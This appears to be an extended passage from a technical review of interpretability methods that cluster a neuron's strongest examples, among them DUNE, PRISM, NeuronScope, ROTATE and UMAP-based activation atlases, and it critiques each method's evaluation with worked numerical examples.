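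Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) extended this approach in *DUNE*. They cluster the contributions and then divide the neuron's incoming weights among several new units, giving each unit mainly the weights that matter for its own cluster. Unlike concept vectors made from centroids, these units have activations that add up exactly to the neuron's, because their weights add up to the original weights. The network's output therefore doesn't change.

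They also tested centroids of activation vectors directly, on the vision model DINOv2. The coherence score in the table below measures how similar the activation vectors are across a unit's 100 strongest images. Each vector comes from the part of the image where the unit is most active. The prediction score measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation on new images, including weak activations. HDBSCAN is a clustering algorithm that groups tightly packed points and leaves out scattered ones.

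| Source of the new units | Coherence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Weights divided at random | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| Centroids of activations, k-means | 78.6 | 27.3 |
| Centroids of activations, HDBSCAN | 80.1 | 25.7 |
| Contributions, k-means | 52.7 | 35.6 |
| Contributions, HDBSCAN (DUNE) | 64.9 | 34.1 |

The centroids have the highest coherence, but Bağcı and colleagues note that this score is calculated in the same space in which the centroids were found. The centroids do clearly worse on prediction. Three vision-language models also judged sets of nine top images for coherence. They preferred DUNE's units to both kinds of centroid and ranked the k-means centroids below even the random division. These judgments are the most direct evidence against clustering raw activations, although the experiment covers only one layer of one network and the judges were models rather than people.

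### How many concepts a neuron has

The distance threshold largely determines how many concepts the original method finds. Neuron 1 in Inception V3 responds to underwater scenes, some of which show scuba divers. O'Mahony and colleagues show how the clusters for this neuron and neuron 35 change with the threshold.

| Threshold | Neuron 1 | Neuron 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 clusters: underwater scenes, divers | 3 clusters: apples, sports, nets |
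| 20 | 1 cluster | 2 clusters |
| 30 | 1 cluster | 1 cluster |

They present this as an advantage, because users can choose how fine the concepts should be. But it also means the method can't determine how many concepts a neuron has. A threshold of 20 groups divers with underwater scenes and keeps apples separate from sport, which matches common sense, but you would need to look at the pictures to know that.

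A threshold chosen for one number of images also doesn't carry over to another. Under Ward linkage, larger clusters merge at greater heights even if the distance between them stays the same. With 25 copies of each input in the worked example, the two groups would merge at a height of 59.5 instead of 11.9.

The cleaning steps also matter, since they left only 52 of neuron 35's top 100 images. The nets may have been a coincidence or a third concept that was rare in this dataset, and the rule about five images has the same effect in either case. Both papers acknowledge that the results depend on the data used for clustering. For instance, neuron 1 could not have had a cluster of divers if the data had contained no pictures of them.

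Later methods choose the number of clusters automatically, often with the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

For input E this is (8.42 − 0.87) / 8.42 = 0.90, close to the maximum of 1. Researchers try several numbers of clusters and keep the number with the highest average score. But the score needs at least two clusters, so it can't show that a single cluster would be better.

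*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) uses this score to help rank the neurons of a ResNet by how polysemantic they are. The method groups each neuron's top 50 image patches, allowing only two to five clusters. The ranking was unstable when 40 patches were used instead of 50, with a correlation of only about 0.42 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order.

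They also rotated the vectors at random to estimate how much clustering would appear by chance. But rotation leaves every distance between the vectors unchanged, so any clusters remain and the comparison shows very little.

HDBSCAN can return a single cluster, but it still needs a minimum cluster size. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted either this minimum or the number of examples until DUNE produced about as many units as the SAEs they compared it with. Their main setting used the 400,000 strongest patches for each neuron, roughly a sixth of the patches they sampled. This set is much broader than a top 100 and likely includes more concepts.

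So it is not surprising that estimates of how common polysemantic neurons are differ so much. O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they analysed. Dreyer and colleagues concluded that most neurons respond to one concept, though a few hundred of the 2,048 in one layer stood out as more polysemantic. In one of the DUNE experiments, 673 of 768 neurons split. All three results could be right, since the studies used different networks, but their settings differ too much to compare the figures.

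### Faceted or polysemantic

People who agree on the clusters could still disagree about what they mean. Divers and coral are both found underwater, so neuron 1 looks faceted and could reasonably be described as an underwater neuron. Neuron 35 looks polysemantic because apples and sports pitches have no obvious connection, so a single description would be misleading.

The top images for neuron 271 in one of the ResNets show dogs and toy windmills, and CLIP separates the two. Dreyer and colleagues think the neuron responds to a triangular shape found in both the dogs' ears and the windmills. If so, splitting the neuron would turn one concept into two. They ask whether the aim should be to separate things that look different to people or things that the network treats differently.

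O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that it may help to think of concepts as varying continuously in activation space. On that view, whether divers are a separate concept from underwater scenes may depend only on where we choose to divide the range.

Experiments can narrow down some cases. If the neuron that responds to donuts and carrots is a food neuron, it should also respond to bread and soup. If it doesn't, "food" is too broad, and the neuron is better described as responding to two separate things. Similarly, if neuron 271 responds to triangles, it should respond to them on objects other than dogs and windmills.

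*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a check of this kind, but uses it to test the name of each cluster. The method crops a neuron's top 20 images to the active region, clusters the crops, and uses CLIP to pick two names for each cluster from a fixed list. It then uses an image generator to make new pictures from each name and measures how reliably those pictures activate the neuron.

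One neuron had two candidate names, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Pictures generated from the first name had an activation rate of 98%, and pictures from the second only 26%, so the second name was probably wrong. Across the second-to-last layer of a ResNet, the average rate was 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method tested.

A high rate doesn't show exactly what the neuron responds to, because a generated picture of a curly coat will usually contain a whole dog. If a neuron responds to some foods but not others, the test gives an intermediate rate for "food", and someone still has to decide whether that rate is high enough to say the neuron responds to one concept.

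## Clustering the strongest examples in language models

In language models, researchers also sort a neuron's strongest examples before naming them, but it is harder to decide what to compare in text. A neuron may respond to a single token in a passage of several hundred words, and two passages on the same subject may activate it for different reasons. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) compares the neuron's input at the token that activates it most. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) compares whole texts. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) compares pieces of draft descriptions of the neuron instead of the examples.

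### Clustering what the neuron receives

A neuron's activation depends on the dot product of its weights w and the vector h that it receives from earlier layers. Foote keeps the list of products instead of adding them up, and calls it a neuron embedding:

e = (h₁w₁, h₂w₂, …, h_N w_N)

If a weight is close to zero, the corresponding entry of h has almost no effect on e, even when that entry is large. Here are three invented tokens that activate a neuron with weights (2, 2, 0.1, 0.1). The first two entries of h are large for numbers and question marks, and the last two are large for recipes and football reports.

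| Token | h | e | Sum of e |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, a number in a recipe | (5, 0, 6, 0) | (10, 0, 0.6, 0) | 10.6 |
| Q, a number in a football report | (5, 0, 0, 6) | (10, 0, 0, 0.6) | 10.6 |
| R, a question mark in a recipe | (0, 5, 6, 0) | (0, 10, 0.6, 0) | 10.6 |

Foote measures distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity. With the plain vectors h, P is closer to R (0.41) than to Q (0.59), so the two recipes are grouped together. The neuron embeddings group the two numbers instead, because P is almost identical to Q (0.004) and far from R (0.996). The second grouping better explains why the neuron activated.

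Foote applied this to every neuron in GPT2-small, a language model with 12 layers. He ran 10,000 web texts through the model and, for each neuron, kept up to 100 that reached at least 75% of its highest known activation. He took the first 100 he found instead of the strongest 100, to include more examples below the maximum. He then used agglomerative clustering, merging clusters up to a distance of 0.5.

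One neuron in layer 7 had six clusters. Two of them were about numbers of events, and they were close together in the tree of merges. The tree can therefore show which of a neuron's concepts are related, information that a flat list of clusters would omit.

For another neuron, examples of a common behaviour outnumbered those of a rare one by almost 50 to 1. With at most 100 examples, only about two would show the rare behaviour. Someone who read ten of the hundred at random would have only a 19% chance of seeing at least one of them, so clustering helps here. But two examples are very little evidence, and O'Mahony and colleagues' rule of dropping clusters with fewer than five images would have removed them.

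Foote compared the clusters with those from the plain vectors h. Typical distances across all the model's neurons were as follows.

| Vectors used | Within clusters | Between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vectors h | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Neuron embeddings e | 0.21 | 0.73 |

The neuron embeddings give tighter and better separated clusters, and Foote infers that they better capture what the examples have in common. This is weak evidence, because he measured each set of distances in the same space he used to form the clusters. Bağcı and colleagues noted the same problem with their coherence score for images. Foote also had the impression that the clusters from neuron embeddings contained fewer errors, but he did not count the errors.

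Another problem is that e depends on the axes of activation space, which can be arbitrary, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out. Suppose we rotate the first two axes in the example by 45 degrees, for both inputs and weights. Every activation stays the same, because rotation doesn't change dot products. But the weights become (2.83, 0, 0.1, 0.1), P becomes (3.54, −3.54, 6, 0) and R becomes (3.54, 3.54, 6, 0). P and R now both have the neuron embedding (10, 0, 0.6, 0), and all three tokens fall into one cluster. We would therefore count one concept instead of two, even though the neuron's computation hasn't changed.

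Foote argues that neuron embeddings reduce the risk of adding structure from outside because they come from the model's own computation. The example shows that the choice of axes can add such structure. It is unclear how much this matters in GPT2-small, where training may have given some axes a special role.

Foote also proposed the distances as a measure of polysemanticity and tried them in SAE training, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. He added a penalty for latents whose activating inputs had dissimilar neuron embeddings. The mean distance fell from 0.21 to 0.08, as expected when training minimises it, and the share of latents that never activated fell from 23.8% to 3.7%. But replacing the network's activations with the SAE's reconstruction lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 without the penalty. Foote tentatively judged the latents easier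 to interpret and suggested that they had become broader.

### Clustering whole texts

Kopf and colleagues' method, PRISM, works as follows:

1. It runs excerpts of 512 tokens from a web corpus through the model and ranks them by their mean activation. It then takes 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1%.
2. A separate model, trained to represent the meaning of sentences, turns each excerpt into a vector. K-means sorts these vectors into five clusters.
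3. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster, with brackets around the most active tokens, and writes a short description of what they share.

The result is five descriptions for every neuron or SAE latent. The sentence model turns each description into a vector, and the polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity over the ten pairs. Despite its name, a lower score means that the direction is more polysemantic.

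The description score tests each description separately. Gemini writes ten texts that fit the description, and the researchers compare the direction's mean activation on each of these with its mean activation on each of 1,000 unrelated texts. The score, called AUC or AUROC, is the share of these 10,000 pairs in which the text written from the description has the higher mean activation. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

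Kopf and colleagues tested about 60 directions in each of four sets. The table gives the average description scores.

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small latents | Gemma 2 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Best method with one description | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
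| One description of the five strongest texts | – | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The best method with a single description varied by model. It was the pipeline of Bills and colleagues for GPT-2 XL and Neuronpedia, a public website of automated descriptions, for Gemma 2. The dash replaces a figure that is probably a copying error, because the published table repeats the GPT-2 Small results in the GPT-2 XL column. One of the repeated percentages is possible with 59 directions but not with the 60 tested in GPT-2 XL.

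Kopf and colleagues base their claim that PRISM describes neurons more accurately on the first row, where PRISM gets five attempts and the other methods get one. The average is a fairer comparison, because the test measures only whether texts that fit a description activate the neuron. A correct description of one concept should therefore pass even if the neuron also responds to four others. On average, PRISM's descriptions scored about the same as those of Bills and colleagues in one set, and lower than the best alternative in the other three.

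The last row is the closest test of what clustering adds, because Kopf and colleagues used PRISM's prompt without the clusters. The single description scored higher than PRISM's average in all three sets with a usable figure. The comparison isn't exact, because they used a newer, lighter Gemini model for this row after Google had withdrawn Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Kopf and colleagues conclude from the latents' low scores that neurons are easier to interpret reliably. The scores may also be low because PRISM ranks texts by their mean activation. A latent that activates strongly at one token in 512 has a mean close to zero, so its clearest examples may not rank in the top 1%. Neuronpedia's descriptions of the Gemma latents scored 0.62 on the same test, so the latents themselves can't be the whole explanation.

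### Topics and tokens

PRISM's main example is neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had labelled "possibly monosemantic". Three of PRISM's new descriptions of the neuron are listed below, each with the mean activation of its cluster.

| Description, shortened | Mean activation | Description score |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, quantities and time periods | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Personal experiences or opinions | 0.42 | 0.98 |
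| Indefinite articles before certain nouns | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The scores are excellent, but they don't establish that the neuron responds to three different things. It might respond to indefinite articles in all three cases. The cluster about indefinite articles has the highest activation, and texts about time periods or personal experiences may well contain phrases such as "a week" or "a friend". Testing the neuron on texts about quantities that contain no indefinite articles would help to show whether it responds only to the articles.

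The sentence model makes this kind of mistake likely. It receives the whole excerpt but not the neuron's activations, so if a neuron responds to one word, excerpts containing that word will still form separate clusters for cooking, sport and politics. Kopf and colleagues define a concept as a cluster of token-level inputs that produce similar activations in context, but each vector they cluster represents the meaning of 512 tokens.

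An SAE latent in GPT-2 Small seems to be a case of this. One of its descriptions is a person's name containing "ib". Another is the company International Business Machines together with cystic fibrosis, and both "IBM" and "fibrosis" contain those letters. The latent probably responds to the spelling, and the sentence model has split its examples by subject. The description about IBM and fibrosis scored 0.99, because texts about them contain the right letters whether or not the describing model detected the pattern.

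The brackets around active tokens offer some protection. If the same word is in brackets in every cluster, Gemini can name it each time and write five similar descriptions. This depends on Gemini giving the bracketed word priority over the subject of the text, which its instructions encourage but can't guarantee.

Kopf and colleagues also compared PRISM with human judgement. Seven people who had no part in the project described the five clusters for each of eight directions and rated how similar their descriptions were, from 0 to 1. Their ratings broadly agreed with PRISM's polysemanticity scores. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, for example, a human rating was 0.40 and the score was 0.38. But the participants read the same clusters as Gemini. If the sentence model had divided one word's examples by subject, people would have described the subjects, as Gemini would, so their agreement is stronger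 evidence for the descriptions and the scoring than for the clusters.

### Always making five clusters

K-means produces as many clusters as the user requests. PRISM uses five for every neuron, whether the neuron responds to one concept or eight. One description of a Gemma latent reads "Home improvements, dental procedures, taxes, and savings accounts". The cluster it describes could contain several concepts that had to share it, or it could have no real theme.

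Kopf and colleagues reply that a fixed number of clusters keeps the results readable, and that unnecessary clusters are easy to recognise because their descriptions are similar. They show a Gemma latent whose five descriptions all concern time and differ only in context. They also accept that five clusters may miss some of a direction's most important concepts.

The reply works when extra clusters lead to similar descriptions, but less well when the descriptions are poor, because poor descriptions also differ from one another. As a check, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* calculated the polysemanticity score for sets of five descriptions taken at random from different directions. Descriptions of the same direction were usually much more alike than these random sets, but for Llama 3.1 8B the difference was often small. The paper suggests that Llama's neurons respond to more varied things.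 However, PRISM's average description score for these neurons was only 0.52, so many of the descriptions may have had little to do with the neuron.

In GPT-2 XL, using more clusters raised the score of the best description but lowered the average score. According to Kopf and colleagues, this happens because the best clusters become more specific while other coherent patterns split into near-duplicates.

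Part of the rise in the best score would occur even if the descriptions were worthless. Each score rests on only ten generated texts, so luck matters. If a description has no connection to the neuron and the texts are independent, its score averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((10 + 1,000 + 1) / (12 × 10 × 1,000)) = 0.092

The highest of several such scores is usually above 0.5, and it increases with the number of attempts. Treating the scores as normally distributed gives these averages:

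| Worthless descriptions to choose from | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the best score | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

PRISM's two main sanity checks both used GPT-2 XL. The first gave each neuron descriptions that Gemini had written for other neurons. The second replaced the texts that activated the neuron most strongly with random ones, put these into clusters at random, and had Gemini describe the clusters.

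| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Shuffled between neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Written from random texts | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Shuffled descriptions score 0.52 on average, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The best of five scores 0.65, although the descriptions are equally wrong. With an average of 0.52, luck with ten independent texts would raise the expected best score to about 0.63, which would account for most of the difference. The rest may arise because texts written from the same description resemble one another, which makes the scores vary more.

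PRISM therefore gets a best-of-five score of about 0.65 even for descriptions unrelated to the neuron, which makes 0.65 a better baseline than 0.5 for the original 0.85. Kopf and colleagues conclude from the drop after shuffling that the descriptions are faithful to the neurons. The results support the weaker claim that the descriptions contain real information about the neurons, since the originals clearly beat the shuffled ones on both measures. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the best-of-five score fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when another language model, Qwen3 32B, wrote the test texts.

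But neither check shows that clustering helped. Any reasonable description of a neuron's strongest texts should beat a description of some other neuron. The random-text check changes both the texts and the clusters, so it can't separate their effects. A more direct test would keep each neuron's 1,000 strongest texts, divide them into five groups at random, and see whether the descriptions got worse.

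In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues determine the number of clusters automatically for each neuron in a vision model. They argue that fixed numbers limit how well a method extends to other networks and larger models. A similar change to PRISM would avoid forcing five clusters on every neuron, but if the sentence model still separated texts by subject, the number of clusters would only show how many subjects the texts cover.

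### Clustering pieces of a description

NeuronScope has GPT-4o read texts that strongly activate a neuron and write long draft descriptions that include every plausible pattern. GPT-4o then splits the drafts into sentences that each state one condition, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". An embedding model turns the sentences into vectors, HDBSCAN clusters the vectors, and the sentence nearest the centre of each cluster represents that cluster.

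The last stage refines each of these sentences. GPT-4o proposes eight new versions, and another language model uses each version to predict the neuron's activations on held-out texts. Each version's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. GPT-4o is then given the earlier versions with their scores and proposes new ones, for up to five rounds.

Liu and colleagues tested the 200 neurons that activated most often in each of four layers of three models. The ranges below are across layers.

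| Model | Score before refinement | Score after refinement | Descriptions per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 | 4.5–5.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 | 2.3–2.4 |

Refinement raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. But the only numerical comparison is between NeuronScope and its own unrefined version. Both use the same clusters, so the gain comes entirely from rewriting the sentences. If the researchers used the same held-out texts to choose the winning versions and to report the final scores, some of that gain would come from choosing, among up to 40 candidates, one that scored well by chance.

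Llama's lower scores don't necessarily mean its descriptions are worse. Suppose a neuron responds equally to K rare concepts and a description predicts one of them perfectly. On texts where the K concepts appear equally often, the correlation between the description's predictions and the neuron's activations is about 1/√K, which is 0.71 for two concepts and 0.45 for five. Llama's neurons have more descriptions each, so we should expect each description to predict less of the neuron's activation.

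NeuronScope lets the number of concepts vary between neurons, because HDBSCAN chooses the number of clusters. But it counts differently worded conditions, which may overlap. An earlier method described neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama as responding to certain US towns with universities, including Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. NeuronScope gives three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions or events, and any town or city in the world. These could be one concept described at three levels of generality. The third description is wrong unless the neuron responds to every city, in which case the first two add little.

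Neuron 8893, in the same layer, shows how errors in the drafts can survive. Its first draft was about calculation, which none of the six final descriptions mentions. Three of the six describe the "#" sign or the start of a comment in code. One of those three also mentions empty or oddly placed double curly brackets, which appear to be the marks the software put around active tokens to highlight them for GPT-4o.

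Clustering descriptions removes some of the irrelevant content of the original texts, because the descriptions are GPT-4o's attempts to describe what activates the neuron. But if GPT-4o's drafts omit a rare pattern, there is no sentence about it to cluster. Foote's method can still find such a pattern if it occurs in at least one of the collected texts. Liu and colleagues compared their descriptions with an earlier method's only by listing five neurons side by side, and did not measure which descriptions were more accurate.

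### Splitting the weights instead

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) looks for a neuron's concepts in its weights, without clustering anything. It multiplies a weight vector by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. If a few related tokens have extreme scores and the rest are close to average, the vector probably represents one concept.

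They measure this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of each score's distance from the mean in standard deviations. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If ten tokens out of 1,000 score 1 and the others score 0, the kurtosis is 98. Their method, ROTATE, searches for vectors whose scores have high kurtosis and that stay close to the neuron's original weights. After finding one, it hides the tokens that contributed most and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector.

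The vocabulary provides an axis for each token, so the rotation that changed the clusters in the worked example would make no difference here. Rotating the model's internal axes and adjusting the other weights to match leaves the token scores unchanged.

To test the new vectors, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one and write 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A vector passed if the fitting texts activated the original neuron significantly more strongly than the others. Depending on the model and layer, 46% to 71% of ROTATE's vectors passed, compared with 33% to 49% of directions from SAEs and 17% to 25% of random ones. Removing a single vector from the neuron's weights also reduced the neuron's activation on the matching inputs and left its activation on other inputs largely unchanged. Clusters of texts alone can't provide this kind of evidence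 about the neuron's own computation.

When the researchers combined the descriptions of a neuron's vectors, the combined description won two to three times as many head-to-head comparisons as optimised descriptions of the neuron's top-activating inputs. They did not compare ROTATE with methods that cluster those inputs. ROTATE finds the vectors without data but still uses top-activating examples to describe them. It works best in the middle and later layers, where a model's internal vectors correspond more closely to its vocabulary. In layer 4 of Gemma 2, more than half of the vectors failed the test.

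## Nearest neighbours and two-dimensional maps of activations

The clustering methods described so far start from the inputs that activate a direction most strongly. Researchers can also start from one activation and either list its nearest neighbours in the full activation space or project it with many others onto a two-dimensional map to see where it lies among them.

### Listing neighbours

An input's nearest neighbours are the inputs whose whole activation vectors are closest to its own. They often differ from the inputs ranked next to it along one direction, as these three invented photographs show.

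| Photograph | g(x) | Along neuron 1 | Distance from J |
|---|---|---|---|
| J, an apple | (6, 1, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| K, a football pitch | (6, 0, 8) | 6 | 8.06 |
| L, a pear | (4, 1.5, 0.5) | 4 | 2.12 |

J and K have the same activation on neuron 1, so a ranked list puts them side by side. But K is almost four times as far from J as L is, because the third number in K's vector is so different from J's. J's neighbours suggest that its vector as a whole has something to do with fruit, but neuron 1 may respond to something else.

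A nearest-neighbour search always returns results, even if nothing in the dataset resembles the input, so it helps to show the distances too. The neighbours may also share a theme only because most of the dataset does. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by comparing an activation's 10 nearest neighbours with the 10 farthest points in the same part of the space. They accepted a theme only if the neighbours shared it and the farthest points lacked it or showed it much more weakly.

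### How UMAP builds a map

A list covers one activation at a time. To see thousands at once, researchers often use UMAP, an algorithm that turns long vectors into points on a page. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, describe a procedure that amounts to this:

1. Find the k nearest neighbours of every point in the full space.
2. Give each neighbour a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher for closer neighbours.
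3. Combine the two weights for each pair. If one point gives the other a weight of a and gets b in return, their link has strength a + b − ab.
4. Place all the points on the page, using a rough layout calculated from the links.
5. Repeatedly pull linked points together and push randomly chosen points apart, in smaller and smaller steps.

The weight of a neighbour at distance d is

exp(−(d − ρ) / σ)

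where ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. UMAP sets σ separately for each point, so that its weights add up to log₂(k).

Suppose k is 4 and a point has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The weights must add up to 2, which makes them 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. For distances of 10, 20, 30 and 40, σ is ten times larger and the weights are the same. They are also the same for 101, 102, 103 and 104, because UMAP subtracts the smallest distance first. UMAP therefore discards most of the information about how tightly packed the points are before it draws the map.

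Two settings have a large effect on a UMAP plot. The neighbour count, k, sets the scale of the structure it shows. A small k preserves fine detail but tends to break the data into many small pieces, while a large k shows the broad arrangement but blurs the detail. When McInnes and colleagues ran UMAP on random points spread evenly through a cube, low values of k produced apparent structure that wasn't in the data. The other setting, min-dist, controls how closely points can be plotted. McInnes and colleagues consider it essentially aesthetic, so a tight clump may just reflect a low min-dist.

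### What the map distorts

*ScaleMAP* (2026) tested whether sizes on the map reflect sizes in the data. The test data included three X shapes of equal size but with different numbers of points, and three round clusters with equal numbers of points but different spreads. UMAP drew the X shapes at sizes proportional to their numbers of points, and drew the round clusters all the same size. A large island on a map may therefore contain many similar inputs rather than a wide variety. *EmbedOR* (2025) also found UMAP insensitive to density. DensMAP, a variant of UMAP, preserves more of the density but badly distorted the X shapes.

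The gaps between islands are also unreliable. UMAP records distances only between near neighbours, so it does little to make the width of a gap match the original distance. A clear gap doesn't show that the clusters are well separated in the original data either. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) tested UMAP on a dataset altered so that all its points were nearly the same distance apart. UMAP drew much the same clusters as it had before the change, but in different positions.

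Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, measured these distortions on real data about gene activity in individual cells. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original space with its 30 nearest on maps made by UMAP and t-SNE, an older method of the same kind. On average, fewer than 14 of the 30 were the same. They also ranked the cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings on the maps correlated at 0.4 or less with those in the original space. Groups of cells that were all close together looked the same on the maps as groups that were all far apart.

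Some distortion of distances is unavoidable in a two-dimensional map, since at most three points can be equally far from one another on a flat page. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) argues that a map often needs many dimensions to show correctly which points are neighbours and which are not, even when the data form very distinct clusters.

Chari and Pachter concluded that such maps are counterproductive for exploring data. They wrote a program that forces data into the shape of an elephant. The elephant-shaped map preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as UMAP did, or better.

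Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced that result but objected that both measures concern only distances. They checked how often a cell's neighbours on the map were of the same type, and found over 90% for UMAP and t-SNE and under 62% for the elephant. The original researchers had defined the types by clustering, which might favour maps that show clusters, but simulated data with known types led to the same conclusion.

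Lause and colleagues also found that maps preserved fewer than 40% of exact neighbours, so the two papers largely agree on the facts. A point usually lands among others of its type, but most of its true nearest neighbours do not land beside it. A map is therefore reasonable for forming a hypothesis about groups, as Lause and colleagues recommend, as long as someone then tests it in the full space. The percentages come from data on cells and may be different for activations.

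McInnes and colleagues warn that UMAP's approximations can give poor results with fewer than 500 points, so a map of one direction's top 100 examples needs particular care. The layout also changes from run to run, and its axes have no meaning. Anyone reading a map of a single neuron's images, such as the UMAP plots that O'Mahony and colleagues made for neuron 35, should check the groups against distances between the full vectors.

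### Activation atlases

The activation atlas, one of the best-known maps of activations, covers a whole layer. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million photographs through GoogLeNet and took the activation vector at one random position in each. They arranged the vectors with UMAP, divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and generated an image for each average. Across the atlas of one middle layer, the images change from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet, then to bare ground, and finally to beaches and water.

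Carter and colleagues also made atlases that compare two classes. In the one for "grey whale" and "great white shark", an image on the shark side resembled the red stitching on a baseball. They suspected that the network was using the same detector for stitching and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark".

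They tested ten patches of this kind, each on 1,000 photographs, and the network's answer changed to the class they had predicted for about two in five photographs. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check whether covering part of the photograph was enough to change the answer. The atlas suggested the idea, but the evidence that the network confuses the two things comes from the patch tests.

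Carter and colleagues note that two vectors can fall in the same grid cell without being close in the full space, so their average may not resemble any real activation. Centroids from k-means would avoid this, but the images generated from them looked worse. They also traced paths across the map, such as one from a single fruit to many, but cautioned that they didn't know what these paths looked like in the full space. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists trajectories that don't exist in the original data among the known faults of UMAP and t-SNE.

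### Clustering the whole space

Researchers can also cluster a layer's full vectors without making a map. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, did this for BERT, the language model whose neighbourhoods Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested. They took about 210,000 words from news articles, leaving out grammatical words and any word that occurred fewer than two or more than ten times. They then grouped each layer's vectors for these words into 1,000 clusters using Ward linkage.

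Three people examined 279 clusters from the last layer and judged 243 (87%) meaningful. One cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and the closest cluster in the tree of merges contained decimal numbers used for money. A search for standard linguistic categories would have missed many of these groups. Even parts of speech, the best match, fitted only 30% of the 1,000 clusters.

People again chose the number of clusters, because automatic methods such as the silhouette score gave unreliable results. Dalvi and colleagues also tried assigning new words to the cluster with the nearest centroid, but this worked poorly because the clusters had irregular shapes. This suggests that a centroid alone is not enough to describe a region.

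### Regions with their own directions

Shafran and colleagues argue that regions of activation space are a better unit of analysis than single directions. A concept such as emotion may need several dimensions or curve through the space. An SAE would spread such a concept over many latents, with nothing to indicate that they belong together.

They use a statistical model called a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), which describes the space as many overlapping clouds of points. Each cloud has a centroid and a few directions in which its points vary most. An activation x in region k is

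x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where μₖ is the centroid, the columns of Wₖ are the local directions, and z says how far to move along each. Training starts from k-means and then adjusts the regions to make the training activations as probable as possible.

An activation may not belong to the region with the nearest centroid, because a region can spread further in some directions than in others. Suppose region 1 has its centroid at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and region 2 has its centroid at (6, 2), with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The point (4, 0) is 4 from the first centroid and only 2.83 from the second. But it is one standard deviation from the first centroid horizontally and level with it vertically, while it is two standard deviations from the second in both directions. If the regions are equally common, the point has an 89% probability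 of belonging to region 1.

Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with ten local directions per region. Some regions covered a broad topic, such as film genres, while others were as narrow as the word "National". Local directions in the "National" region separated sports leagues from government committees and historic registers.

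Nearby regions sometimes shared a larger theme. A language model compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours and found that 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. Since 39% shared a theme with none of the three, closeness is only a rough guide to meaning.

They also tested whether MFA can locate one piece of information in an activation well enough to change it. This could be the continent a city is in, for example, or the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives the accuracy in per cent. DAS is a method that learns from labelled examples.

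| Method | Gemma, continent | Gemma, multiple choice | Llama, continent | Llama, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 71.7 | 64.9 | 70.6 | 65.6 |
| MFA | 85.7 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 70.5 |
| One factor analyser for the whole space | Same as MFA | 35.0 | Same as MFA | 34.8 |
| DAS | 84.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 91.7 |

MFA beats SAEs throughout, but the third row matters more for the argument about regions. On the continent task, a model with no regions did as well as MFA, so MFA's advantage over SAEs there can't come from dividing the space into regions. The multiple-choice task is much better evidence for regions, although DAS does much better than MFA on it.

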